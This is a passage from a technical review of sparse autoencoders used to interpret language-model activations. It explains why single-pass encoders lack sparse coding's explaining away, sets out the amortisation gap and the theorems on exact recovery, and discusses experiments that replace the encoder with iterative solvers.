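| Lasso with ISTA | Half the squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients | No false features at convergence under the exact recovery condition; objective gap falls as 1/T | 1 to 2 per step | 0.857·d1 + 0.857·d2 + 0.071·d3 |
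| Lasso with FISTA | Same as ISTA | Same as ISTA, but the objective gap falls as 1/T² | 1 to 2 per step | Same as ISTA |

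## What the standard encoder computes

The standard encoder computes almost exactly the first step of ISTA or iterative hard thresholding, but omits the later steps in which those algorithms correct the result.

### One step from zero

When nonnegative ISTA starts from a code of zeros, with step size t and penalty λ, the residual is x itself and the first step gives

z = ReLU(t·Dᵀx − tλ)

This is a ReLU encoder with W = t·Dᵀ and every offset equal to −tλ. Its weights are tied, meaning that its matrix is the transpose of the dictionary, up to scale. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) used the same algorithm to connect soft-threshold features with sparse coding, long before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models.

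Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the other common encoders in the same way. After the gradient step has produced a vector u, the function s solves a small problem exactly: it finds the code v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² plus a penalty. The dictionary does not appear in this problem, so the solution is simple for each penalty:

- If the penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients, the best v subtracts λ from every entry and sets negative results to zero. This is ReLU with an offset.
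- If the penalty is λ for each active feature, keeping a positive entry u costs λ and dropping it costs u²/2. The best v keeps entries above √(2λ) unchanged and drops the rest, which is JumpReLU.
- If at most k features may be active, the best v keeps the k largest positive entries, which is TopK. One step of nonnegative iterative hard thresholding from zero is therefore a TopK encoder.

JumpReLU uses its threshold only to decide whether a feature is active. For an entry of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5, ReLU with an offset of −0.5 returns 0.7, while JumpReLU returns 1.2. The drawback is that JumpReLU's output jumps at the threshold. A small change in the threshold usually does not change the output, so ordinary gradients cannot train the threshold, and Gao and colleagues note that designers have to use approximate gradients.

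BatchTopK also leaves the entries it keeps unchanged, but its threshold during training depends on the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains two activations with encoder values of (1.2, 1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and k, the average number of features kept per activation, is 2. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values, 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the first activation gets three features and the second gets one. After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so the code for an activation doesn't depend on which others are processed with it.

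Gao and colleagues tried a similar switch on TopK autoencoders, replacing TopK with a fixed threshold. Reconstruction was as good as with TopK when fewer features were active than in training, and worse when more were.

All these encoders forbid negative coefficients. Zhu and colleagues drop this restriction and keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, which is the first step of signed hard thresholding. They report better reconstruction on four language models and show a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Such clear opposites may be uncommon. In a blinded audit of their own signed autoencoder and several baselines, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) rarely found a nameable opposition between a feature's two sides.

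### Explaining away

The encoder leaves out the overlap between dictionary vectors. Expanding the squared error shows where it enters:

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖x‖² − zᵀDᵀx + ½zᵀDᵀDz

The matrix DᵀD contains the inner product of every pair of dictionary vectors, with ones on the diagonal. A tied encoder with t = 1 exactly solves the problem with DᵀD replaced by the identity matrix. The two matrices are equal if the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, and the encoder's code is then optimal. Otherwise, the encoder computes each feature's activation as if no other feature were active.

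ISTA takes the overlap into account from its second step. We can write its update as

z ← ReLU(t·Dᵀx + (I − t·DᵀD)z − tλ)

where I is the identity matrix. If feature j is active with coefficient zⱼ, this lowers the input to feature i by t⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩zⱼ. An active feature thus discounts the evidence for every feature that points in a similar direction, which is called explaining away. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call I − t·DᵀD the mutual inhibition matrix.

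In the four-vector example, d3 has the largest inner product with x and therefore the largest coefficient after ISTA's first step. ISTA then subtracts the current code's reconstruction from x to get the residual. With t = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 as before, the inner products of d1 to d4 with the residual are 0.22, 0.22, 0.11 and −0.29, so the second step raises the coefficients of d1 and d2 more than that of d3. By the third step, keeping only the two largest coefficients would select the correct pair, d1 and d2.

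Gregor and LeCun illustrate the problem with two filters that detect edges at nearly the same angle. If an image contains an edge that matches the first filter, that filter alone is enough to reconstruct the edge, but a simple encoder activates both about equally.

TopK makes features compete, since only k can stay active, but it ranks them by the size of their inputs without accounting for their overlap. Two near-duplicates of a strong feature both have large inputs, so TopK tends to keep both and drop a weaker feature that would have explained a different part of the activation.

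### Untied weights

Most sparse autoencoders let W differ from Dᵀ. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder to the decoder's transpose, then let the two change independently during training. Zhu and colleagues describe the free matrix and offsets as a way to approximate the sparse code better than one untrained step can.

If we replace the row of W for d3 with (0, 0, 1.89) and leave the others tied, the new row gives 1 for d3 and 0 for d1 and d2. The encoder values for x = d1 + d2 become (1, 1, 0, 0), and TopK returns the exact code. But d4 alone now gives (0, 0, 1.89, 1), and TopK with k = 2 returns a code with a squared error of 3.57, compared with 0.28 for the tied encoder.

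Which encoder is better depends on the data. If every activation is either d1 + d2 or d4 alone, the untied encoder has the lower average error as long as d4 makes up less than about 23 per cent of them. Training can therefore adjust W for typical overlaps and provide part of the missing correction. It cannot make the correction depend on which other features are active on a particular token, because each row of W applies the same weights to every activation.

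### The amortisation gap

Computing codes with one trained function is called amortised inference, because the cost of training is spread over all the activations that the function later encodes. The price is that some of its codes may be worse than a separate optimisation would find. If f is the encoder and the limit is k, the amortisation gap in squared error for an activation x is

gap(x) = ‖x − Df(x)‖² − min ‖x − Dz‖²

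where the minimum is over all codes z with at most k nonzeros. It is never negative as long as f(x) also respects the limit, and it is zero when the encoder returns an exact code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define the gap with a sparsity penalty added to both terms, and average it over a dataset. The penalty form suits encoders such as JumpReLU, whose number of active features varies. With the limit form, a fair comparison would set k to the number of features that the encoder used on that activation.

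Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead judge the two kinds of inference by how accurately each recovers the true code. This measure can disagree with the first. For example, with signed coefficients, the code on d3 and d4 has no gap in squared error for x, but both of its features are wrong.

Training lowers the average error over a dataset rather than minimising the gap for each activation. That average is the sum of the average minimum error that the dictionary allows and the average gap. The encoder can therefore do badly on rare activations if this helps with common ones. Training also changes the dictionary, and may produce one with a larger minimum error if its codes are easier for the encoder to predict.

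An average gap that is low on the training data may not stay low on other data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a case in which feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 during training. An encoder can then use evidence for feature 2 to activate feature 1, and it will make errors when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead. An iterative solver depends on the training data only through the dictionary, so it cannot use this shortcut to infer a code.

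### Support error and coefficient error

In the four-vector example, a tied TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps d3 and either d1 or d2. If it keeps d1, its code is d1 + 1.2·d3, where the coefficients are the inner products of d1 and d3 with x. Because d1 and d3 overlap, this counts part of x twice, and the reconstruction, (1.72, 0.72, 0.635), is much too large in the first coordinate.

| Code | Features and coefficients | Squared error |
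|---|---|---|
| Tied TopK encoder | 1·d1 + 1.2·d3 | 1.0 |
| Same support, refitted coefficients | 0.4375·d1 + 0.9375·d3 | 0.4375 |
| Exact code | 1·d1 + 1·d2 | 0 |

The refitted code splits the gap of 1.0 into two parts. The coefficient part, 0.5625, could be removed by using better coefficients on the encoder's support. The support part, the remaining 0.4375, can be removed only by choosing different features. The same split works for any activation and any encoder that stays within the limit, and neither part can be negative.

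The coefficient part of the error is easier to reduce. Multiplying both of the encoder's coefficients by 0.63 lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.466, close to the best possible on that support, and the encoder can learn such a scale in training. A perfect refit on every activation is harder, because the least-squares formula contains the inverse of D_SᵀD_S, which changes with the support S, while the encoder computes each coefficient without regard to which other features are active. Refitting also doesn't help someone who reads only the support, since d3 is still wrongly active and d2 is still missing.

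### What newer activation functions repair

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders mainly address the coefficient part of the problem. Training with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients shrinks them, as in the Lasso. Gated autoencoders decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, so the penalty can act on that decision without lowering the strength. JumpReLU does not subtract its threshold from the coefficients, and TopK training has no such penalty.

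These designs also change the support somewhat, because a threshold or a limit removes small positive values that ReLU would let through. Gao and colleagues found evidence that TopK features fire spuriously less often than ReLU features. But none of the designs adds explaining away. In the gated autoencoder of Wieciech and colleagues, both decisions about a feature depend on the inner product of its own dictionary vector with the activation. For d3, that inner product is 1.2 when the activation is x, which does not contain d3, but only 1 when d3 is present alone with a strength of 1. A threshold high enough to keep d3 off for x would therefore also keep it off when it is present alone at that strength.

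Gao and colleagues measured the error due to the coefficients by fixing the features that trained encoders had chosen and optimising only their strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones, as expected if the penalty causes the shrinkage. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both. Refitting removed only part of the difference between the two designs, so the rest must come from their supports or their dictionaries.

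Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, using autoencoders with about four active features. Refitting cut the squared error by 91.2 per cent for the autoencoder with the penalty and raised its coefficients by 22.5 per cent on average. For TopK, it cut the error by 64.8 per cent but barely changed the average coefficient. Many of the TopK coefficients were therefore wrong, although they were not too small on average. Bal attributes this to imperfect training, but an encoder that ignores overlap would produce the same pattern by making some coefficients too large and others too small. The percentages probably would not hold for language models, since four vectors can fit an activation of eight numbers far more easily than 32 can fit one of 2,304.

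Bal also found support errors that cannot be detected by inspecting the dictionary alone. In a deliberately poor TopK autoencoder with k = 13, the closest dictionary vector for 17 of 22 features never became active when the feature was present alone. One of these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature, enough to count as a successful recovery by the usual test. A dictionary can therefore contain nearly the right direction while the encoder fails to use it. This does not prove a gap in squared error, since 13 vectors can reproduce an eight-dimensional activation in many ways.

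### Between one pass and a full solver

An encoder can approximate explaining away if it has more than one layer. Gregor and LeCun took the ISTA update, fixed the number of steps in advance, and made its matrices trainable. The result, called LISTA for Learned ISTA, starts from z = s(Wx) and repeats

z ← s(Wx + Sz)

where s is soft thresholding with learned thresholds and S takes the place of I − t·DᵀD. All steps share the same W and S. The training target is not the input but the optimal code, which a conventional solver computes beforehand for each training example.

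They tested it on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels with a dictionary of 400 vectors. The errors below are average squared distances between the predicted code and the optimal one, not reconstruction errors.

| Method | Code error |
|---|---|
| FISTA, one iteration | 22 |
| Trained single-layer encoder | 4.82 |
| LISTA, one iteration | 2.45 |
| LISTA, three iterations | 2.12 |
| LISTA, seven iterations | 1.62 |

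Training a single layer recovered much of the accuracy that FISTA loses when it stops early, and adding one round of learned inhibition halved the remaining error. FISTA needed 35 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA. Moreau and Bruna (2016) explain that ISTA and FISTA are general methods, which do not exploit the structure of the particular problem or the distribution of its inputs. LISTA gives up that generality, and Gregor and LeCun warn that it may not converge to the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it was trained with.

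The matrix S has n² entries. For a dictionary of 16,384 vectors on Gemma-2-2B, that is 268 million, about seven times as many as in W. Multiplying by S takes little compute when few features are active, but storing and training it takes a lot of memory and compute. In the image experiments, setting about 80 per cent of S to zero raised the error only from about 1.6 to 2.0, so most pairs of features may not need a connection.

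Better codes did not always improve task performance much. Gregor and LeCun also trained classifiers of handwritten digits on the codes. The classifiers mislabelled 2.65 per cent of the digits with codes from a trained single-layer encoder and 2.15 per cent with codes from a solver run to convergence. A classifier can learn to compensate for systematic errors in a code, which a person cannot do if they assume that every active feature is correct.

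*Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2008) proposed predicting a solver's output slightly before LISTA, because optimisation took too much computation for recognising objects. Its encoder had a single layer, so it could not do explaining away. *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) combines the two approaches. FISTA computes the codes during training, and a LISTA encoder with ReLU layers learns to predict them. FISTA starts from the encoder's predictions, and a penalty for moving far from them steers it towards codes that the encoder can learn.

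An encoder trained on codes gets a direct signal when it picks the wrong features, even if they reconstruct the activation well. But it also learns the solver's mistakes. If it were trained on the Lasso's codes for the four-vector example, it would learn to give d3 a small positive coefficient. It needs a dictionary good enough for the solver's codes to be worth copying.

A simpler option is to keep the usual reconstruction loss and add ordinary layers to the encoder, without the structure of ISTA. O'Neill and colleagues include such an encoder in their comparisons, with the same linear decoder as a standard sparse autoencoder. The extra layers can learn interactions between features, but their structure doesn't make them discount overlapping evidence.

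A solver can also start from the encoder's code instead of from zero. With the Lasso, this affects only the speed, because the problem is convex, but with a hard limit on the number of features, it can change which solution the solver reaches. In the four-vector example, iterative hard thresholding started from the tied encoder's code stays on d1 and d3, so it removes all of the gap caused by wrong coefficients but none of the gap caused by the wrong support.

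## Why a single-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code

An encoder that applies one matrix multiplication and a ReLU cannot return the right code for every activation, however well it is trained. O'Neill and colleagues proved this in a few lines for any weight matrix W.

### The theorem

O'Neill and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. Each code has at most k nonzero coefficients, where k is at least 2, and every such code can occur.
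2. The activation is exactly Dz, without noise, and has fewer dimensions than there are features, so d < n.
3. The dictionary has the restricted isometry property and d is at least k·log(n/k), so that compressed sensing can recover the code.
4. The encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU.

By the theorem, such an encoder has a nonzero amortisation gap in recovering the true code, meaning it gets at least one allowed code wrong. If codes are unique and the encoder uses at most k features, it also has a gap in squared error, since only the true code has zero error.

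The proof does not use the third assumption, which is included to ensure that some other method would succeed, so that the failure can be attributed to the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues write that the encoder is insufficient "even in solvable cases".

### The proof

Let A be the n-by-n matrix WD. Its entry A_ij is the value the encoder computes for feature i when only feature j is active, with strength 1. Suppose the encoder recovers every nonnegative code with at most two active features.

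- When only feature i is active, the output for i must be 1, so A_ii = 1. The output for every other feature j must be 0, so A_ji is zero or negative.
- When features i and j are both active, the value for i is A_ii + A_ij, which must again be 1. Therefore A_ij = 0.

Repeating the second step for every pair shows that A is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But W acts on only the d numbers in the activation, so WD has rank at most d, which is a contradiction because d < n.

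O'Neill and colleagues state the theorem for codes of either sign, which the encoder has to recover up to sign. That case is even simpler, because reversing the sign of a single active feature reverses the sign of its encoder value, and a ReLU cannot return 1 for both values.

The second step is why k must be at least 2. When only one feature is active, negative entries in A cause no errors because the ReLU removes them. In the first section's example of three directions in a plane, A_ij = −0.5 for every pair, so the encoder is correct when one feature is active but wrong when two are. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves more generally that a sparse autoencoder can recover the features fully if no two dictionary vectors have a positive inner product and almost every input has only one active feature.

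### Offsets and TopK

O'Neill and colleagues write that the theorem also holds for encoders with offsets, but they do not give a proof. A slight change to the argument supplies one. Let features i and j have strengths a and b, and let c_i be the offset of feature i. If the encoder returns the right coefficient for i, then

a·A_ii + b·A_ij + c_i = a

This can hold for all positive a and b only if A_ii = 1, A_ij = 0 and c_i = 0, so A is again the identity. The argument requires only that the activation function leave the values it keeps unchanged. JumpReLU and TopK also do this, so a single-pass encoder with either one cannot return exact coefficients for every code.

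TopK may still find the correct support, because it only has to rank the true features highest. In the four-vector example, a single encoder can do this for every pair of features with strength 1. Given an activation (x₁, x₂, x₃), it assigns d1 to d4 the values x₁ + 0.2, x₂ + 0.2, 1 and x₃ + 0.24. Since d3 always gets 1, TopK keeps it whenever fewer than two of the other values exceed 1.

| True code | Encoder values for d1, d2, d3, d4 | Features kept | Squared error |
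|---|---|---|---|
| d1 + d2 | 1.2, 1.2, 1, 0.24 | d1, d2 | 0.08 |
| d1 + d3 | 1.8, 0.8, 1, 0.77 | d1, d3 | 0.64 |
| d2 + d3 | 0.8, 1.8, 1, 0.77 | d2, d3 | 0.64 |
| d1 + d4 | 1.2, 0.2, 1, 1.24 | d1, d4 | 0.10 |
| d2 + d4 | 0.2, 1.2, 1, 1.24 | d2, d4 | 0.10 |
| d3 + d4 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1.77 | d3, d4 | 0.59 |

All six supports are correct, although every code has a nonzero error. But the trick works only if the strengths are known. If d1 and d2 are active at strength 0.5, their values fall to 0.7 and TopK wrongly keeps d3.

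TopK cannot get every support right either if strengths can be arbitrarily small and n is at least d + 2. Suppose k = 2 and feature i is active together with a second feature that fades towards zero. Until it vanishes, the second feature must rank above all the inactive ones. Since the second feature could be any feature other than i, all of these must tie in the limit. Each column of A is therefore constant except for a larger entry on the diagonal, and such a matrix has rank at least n − 1, which is more than d. In practice, noise would hide very weak features, so this failure matters less than the one at half strength.

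### One feature that no cut-off can detect

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a single-pass encoder can be unable to recover even the support. In the four-vector example, d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.6·d2 + 0.529·d4. If every active vector has strength 1, no weights and offset can make the encoder's value for d3 positive when d3 is active alone but zero or negative when any one or two of d1, d2 and d4 are active.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₄ be the inner products of the encoder's row for d3 with d1, d2 and d4, and let c be its offset. The feature fires on d3 alone if

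0.6p₁ + 0.6p₂ + 0.529p₄ + c > 0

If c is zero or positive, silence on the single features requires p₁, p₂ and p₄ each to be at most −c. Multiplying these three inequalities by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.529 and adding them gives

0.6p₁ + 0.6p₂ + 0.529p₄ ≤ −1.729c

The value on d3 is therefore at most −0.729c, which is not positive.

If c is negative, the single features no longer settle the matter, but the pairs do. Silence on them requires p₁ + p₂, p₁ + p₄ and p₂ + p₄ each to be at most −c. Multiplying by 0.3355, 0.2645 and 0.2645 and adding gives

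0.6p₁ + 0.6p₂ + 0.529p₄ ≤ −0.8645c

The value on d3 is then at most 0.1355c, which is negative. So for any offset, an encoder that does not activate on the other features or their pairs also fails to activate on d3.

The previous section showed this conflict for a threshold on the inner product with d3. The inequalities extend it to every row of W, and to larger dictionaries. If a dictionary vector is a sum of others with coefficients between 0 and 1 that total at most k, no single projection with a cut-off can detect it and also stay below the cut-off for every combination of up to k of the others.

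### Recovery can still be easy

These limits have nothing to do with NP-hardness. The four-vector example has only six pairs to try, and for nonnegative codes with at most two active features there is even a formula for the strength of d3:

z₃ = min(x₁/0.6, x₂/0.6, x₃/0.529)

If d3 is absent, at least one coordinate of the activation is zero, so the minimum is zero. If d3 is present, at most one other feature is active, and it can raise only one of the three ratios. The other two still equal the strength of d3, so the minimum does too. Subtracting z₃·d3 from the activation leaves the strengths of d1, d2 and d4 as its coordinates.

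A small network can compute this formula, because min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). Two rounds of ReLU give the minimum of three numbers, so a slightly deeper encoder can recover all of these codes exactly, which no single-pass encoder can do. The rank argument fails for a deeper encoder because the first ReLU can produce more than d independent numbers for the next layer. O'Neill and colleagues exclude LISTA and other multi-layer encoders from their theorem.

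The earlier hardness results cover polynomial-size encoders of any depth, but only for specially constructed dictionaries. The rank argument applies to every dictionary with more vectors than dimensions, including random ones for which basis pursuit finds the true code in polynomial time.

### Overlap and noise

The rank argument needs more features than dimensions and no noise. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result that assumes noise but does not need more features than dimensions. In their model, each feature is independently either present with strength 1 or absent, and the activation x is the sum of the vectors present plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's vector is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other dictionary vector, then no weights w, offset c and function f make f(w·x + c) equal, for every x, to the exact probability that the feature is present given x.

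With two features, the reason is visible in the formula. Let v₁ and v₂ be their vectors and g the inner product of the two, and let the noise have variance 1. Write a₂(x) for the log-odds that feature 2 would have if feature 1 were known to be absent. As x changes, the log-odds of feature 1 increase fastest in the direction

v₁ + [σ(a₂(x) − g) − σ(a₂(x))]·v₂

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. When the activation makes feature 2 almost certainly present or almost certainly absent, the bracket is near zero and the direction is v₁. When feature 2 is in doubt and g is positive, the bracket is negative, and the direction tilts away from v₂ because evidence against feature 2 is now evidence for feature 1. A function of one projection can only ever increase fastest along one fixed line, so it cannot follow this change.

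Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the result with two causes of wet grass. Rain adds 2 to the wetness of a lawn and 3 to that of a roof, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. Each cause has a prior probability of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. There are as many measurements as causes, so without noise a linear readout would be exact. For example, half the lawn reading minus a third of the roof reading would show whether the sprinkler was on. With noise, the weight that the roof reading should get depends on the readings. The table gives the probability that the sprinkler was on for a lawn reading of 2.

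| Method | Roof reading of 1.5, equally likely with or without rain | Roof reading of 3, indicating rain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Iterative inference | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best single projection found | 0.139 | 0.064 |

The single projection lowers the sprinkler's probability when the roof is wet, but by too little. Its probabilities diverged from the exact ones by 0.022 nats on average, compared with 0.009 for iterative inference. Iterative inference is also inexact because it treats the two causes as independent once the readings are known.

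Vafaii and colleagues also prove that their iterative method, run for long enough, beats every single-projection encoder on this measure, but only when the overlap is moderate compared with the noise. For vectors of equal length, this condition holds if they are shorter than two standard deviations of the noise. With stronger signals, the iterative method can settle on a wrong explanation, and the proof no longer applies.

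The theorem about single projections covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, gated encoders whose two parts share weights, and BatchTopK with the fixed threshold it uses after training. In all of these, one projection of the activation determines each feature's output. The theorem does not cover TopK, because whether TopK keeps a feature also depends on the values of the other features. It therefore leaves open whether TopK computes the right probability.

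### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

An inexact encoder could still be good enough if its errors were small, and the rank of A gives a first estimate of how large they must be. Since A has rank at most d, if all n of its diagonal entries are 1, the squares of all its entries add up to at least n²/d. The root-mean-square size of the off-diagonal entries is then at least the classical minimum for the coherence of n vectors in d dimensions, even with untied weights. For 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, this minimum is 0.019.

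An error of 0.019 from one active feature is harmless. But if 32 features are active at strength 1 and their errors all have the same sign, the errors add up to about 0.6, enough to make an absent feature look present. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically total about 0.11. People who disagree about how serious the encoder's limits are mostly disagree about which of these cases is relevant.

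Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study the first case in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They ask how many dimensions a model needs for a linear readout to estimate every feature's strength to within ε, for every code with at most k active features, each of strength at most 1. The readout vectors may differ from the dictionary vectors, as in an untied encoder.

On the order of k²·log n dimensions are enough, because that many allow n random directions whose inner products are all below ε/k, and k of them together contribute less than ε. Garg and colleagues prove that hardly any improvement is possible, since the number of dimensions must be at least on the order of

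(k²/log k)·log(n/k)

The proof again starts from the rank of A. A low-rank matrix with diagonal entries near 1 must have a large off-diagonal entry, and so must every large enough block of A that uses the same indices for its rows and columns. Interfering pairs are therefore so common that some feature has at least 2k others that each shift its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of these shifts have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, they shift the reading by more than ε.

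Nonlinear recovery needs only about k·log(n/k) dimensions, which gave the earlier estimate of 920 for a million features with 100 active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues get about 20,000 for a linear readout of the same features, while a typical language model has an activation size of 4,096. Both estimates omit an unknown constant. The 20,000 figure only illustrates how the requirement grows, because with these values the lower bound applies only if the permitted error exceeds 2.24, which is too large to be useful for features whose strength is at most 1. With 10 active features, the theorem covers errors as small as 0.07, and the same formulas give 500 dimensions for a linear readout and 115 for nonlinear recovery.

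Adding an offset and a ReLU does not help much. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for features that are either on or off, where the readout only has to put each feature on the correct side of a threshold. The bound therefore applies to recovering the support, not just the coefficients. It holds for any increasing activation function that acts on each value separately, which again excludes TopK.

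### Every code or most codes

These results all require the encoder to succeed on every allowed code, or on every activation. In practice, an encoder receives activations from one language model processing ordinary text, and earlier theorems show that a single layer can do well on typical codes.

*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) proves that one ReLU layer whose weights are close to the true dictionary finds the correct support with a probability that approaches 1 as k grows. The proof assumes that the strengths are random numbers between two positive limits and that the coherence is well below 1/k.

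Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, prove similar results for several kinds of data. The result that allows the most active features assumes coefficients with random signs, which let interference cancel. An encoder with a hard threshold then recovers the signs and the support with high probability for up to about d/log d active features, or about 300 for d = 2,304, ignoring constants. For the nonnegative codes that autoencoders usually produce, the coherence must again be well below 1/k, and k cannot exceed a limit that Nguyen and colleagues call "rather restrictive". *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method for sparse autoencoders recovers all the features of a statistical model. This result is about the dictionary, so it does not imply that every code is correct.

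O'Neill and colleagues reply that the earlier theorems assume random codes and weights that start near the true dictionary, and allow a small chance of failure, whereas their own theorem concerns exact recovery of every code. They are right, and the results are consistent. But randomness does not always explain the difference. In the theorem of Rangamani and colleagues, if the largest possible strength is at most twice the average, the cut-off exceeds any possible interference, so the layer always gets the support right. This is possible because the theorem requires only the support to be recovered and because the coherence is so low.

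Low coherence is hard to achieve in a large dictionary. If 32 features of strength 1 are active, a tied encoder is guaranteed to separate them from the rest when the coherence is below 1/63, or about 0.016. However, 16,384 vectors in 2,304 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.019. A guarantee for autoencoders of this size therefore has to cover typical codes rather than every code.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, provides one. If the dictionary vectors point in random directions and the support is chosen independently of them, a tied linear readout without noise gives every strength to within ε, with a failure probability of at most q, whenever

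d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/q)

The number of dimensions required now grows with k instead of k². An error below 0.5 is enough to distinguish features of strength 1 from absent ones. With that tolerance and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula allows up to 19 active features for 16,384 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions. For a million features with 100 active, it requires about 15,300 dimensions. Growth in proportion to k therefore does not guarantee that existing models have enough dimensions, although the bound is conservative and fewer may be enough.

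Real features also do not have random directions or occur independently. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may point in similar directions. Their interference then helps a linear readout, because each feature's presence is evidence for the other. In a text about Christmas in July, the same overlap makes "December" look present when it is not. A guarantee for typical codes does not cover such cases, and a researcher studying how a model handles unusual combinations will meet many of them.

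## Replacing the encoder while keeping its dictionary

After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers can discard its encoder, keep the dictionary and compute every code with a solver. If the codes improve, the encoder was the problem, but if they stay as bad, the problem is probably the dictionary, which no solver can fix. Experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other, and two versions of one paper draw opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement arises because some experiments measure reconstruction and others measure recovery of the true code.

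### Gradient pursuit on trained dictionaries

Lewis Smith ran an early test at Google DeepMind in 2024 and called the method inference-time optimisation. Smith took several autoencoders, trained with different sparsity penalties on the activations of a one-layer language model, and replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit. Smith then measured loss recovered, which is how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on reconstructions instead of its own activations. At 100 per cent, it predicts as well as before, and at 0 per cent, it does as badly as if the activations were all zeros.

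At the same number of active features, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders. It did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a stronger solver could not make up for an untrained dictionary.

A solver can also use one dictionary with many different values of k, so dictionaries can be compared at equal sparsity. The best one came from an autoencoder with an average of 99 active features, and it remained the best even when gradient pursuit could use far fewer. Smith confirmed this without a solver by keeping only the encoder's largest values. With 20 active features, a dictionary trained with about 100 recovered more of the loss than one trained with 20. Results were similar in other parts of the network and in larger models. A likely explanation is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later finding that a low limit on active features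 mixes features together.

The solver and the encoder did not always agree on which features were active. Smith set gradient pursuit to about 40 active features, matching one of the autoencoders, and compared the two coefficients of a single interpretable feature across many activations. The coefficients were highly correlated when the feature was strongly active, but barely correlated when it was weakly active. This is weak evidence because it concerns one arbitrarily chosen feature. The comparison at equal L0 may also favour the solver somewhat. Encoders produce many tiny coefficients that count towards L0 but hardly affect the reconstruction, while gradient pursuit tends to give any feature it selects a large coefficient.

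One reader of the post suspected that gradient pursuit had mostly relearned the encoder, and that its advantage came from meaningless adjustments to weak activations. Smith replied that the team had already tried two simpler fixes. One kept the encoder's k largest features and optimised only their coefficients, and the other rescaled the coefficients to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so it must also have chosen better features, at least for reconstruction. It therefore reduced both the support and coefficient parts of the amortisation gap.

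Smith also mentioned that gradient pursuit tends to choose new features that are almost perpendicular to those already chosen. If two similar features were both present, the algorithm could easily miss one of them, and the omission might hardly change the loss recovered.

### Known codes and known dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues generated their own activations, so they knew the true codes. Most of their tests used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time and strengths drawn from a standard normal distribution. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. To compute it, they paired every learned feature with a true one, correlated each pair's coefficients across all the activations, and averaged the absolute correlations. A score of 1 means the method recovers the true codes up to the order, scale and sign of the features.

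O'Neill and colleagues first trained the encoders to predict the true codes. A multilayer encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than a standard single-pass encoder. They repeated this test, but not the others, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time. The difference was slightly larger there, even though they trained on 500,000 examples. The multilayer encoders overtook the standard one after about 3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, whatever their width.

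When O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary instead, the encoders had to learn from reconstruction error alone. The multilayer encoder scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard one. A third method, which started from the standard encoder's output and optimised each code separately with a Lasso objective, scored highest. Better inference therefore did recover more of the true code when the dictionary was correct.

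When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, however, optimising the codes on the autoencoder's dictionary scored about the same as using its encoder. Sparse coding, which also optimises the codes during training, scored more than 10 per cent higher than the other methods on the codes and about 10 per cent higher than the autoencoder on the dictionary. Its advantage was largest in settings where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible.

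O'Neill and colleagues also made some features active more often and more strongly than others. The table gives approximate scores.

| What the experimenters supplied | Score with equally common features | Score with unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| True codes (multilayer encoders) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary (best methods) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Unequal feature frequencies raised the scores when the true codes or dictionary were available and lowered them when neither was. This is likely because a few common features make most codes easier to predict, while rare features provide few examples for learning their directions. Language models probably have many rare features, so their dictionaries may be harder to learn than the main experiments suggest.

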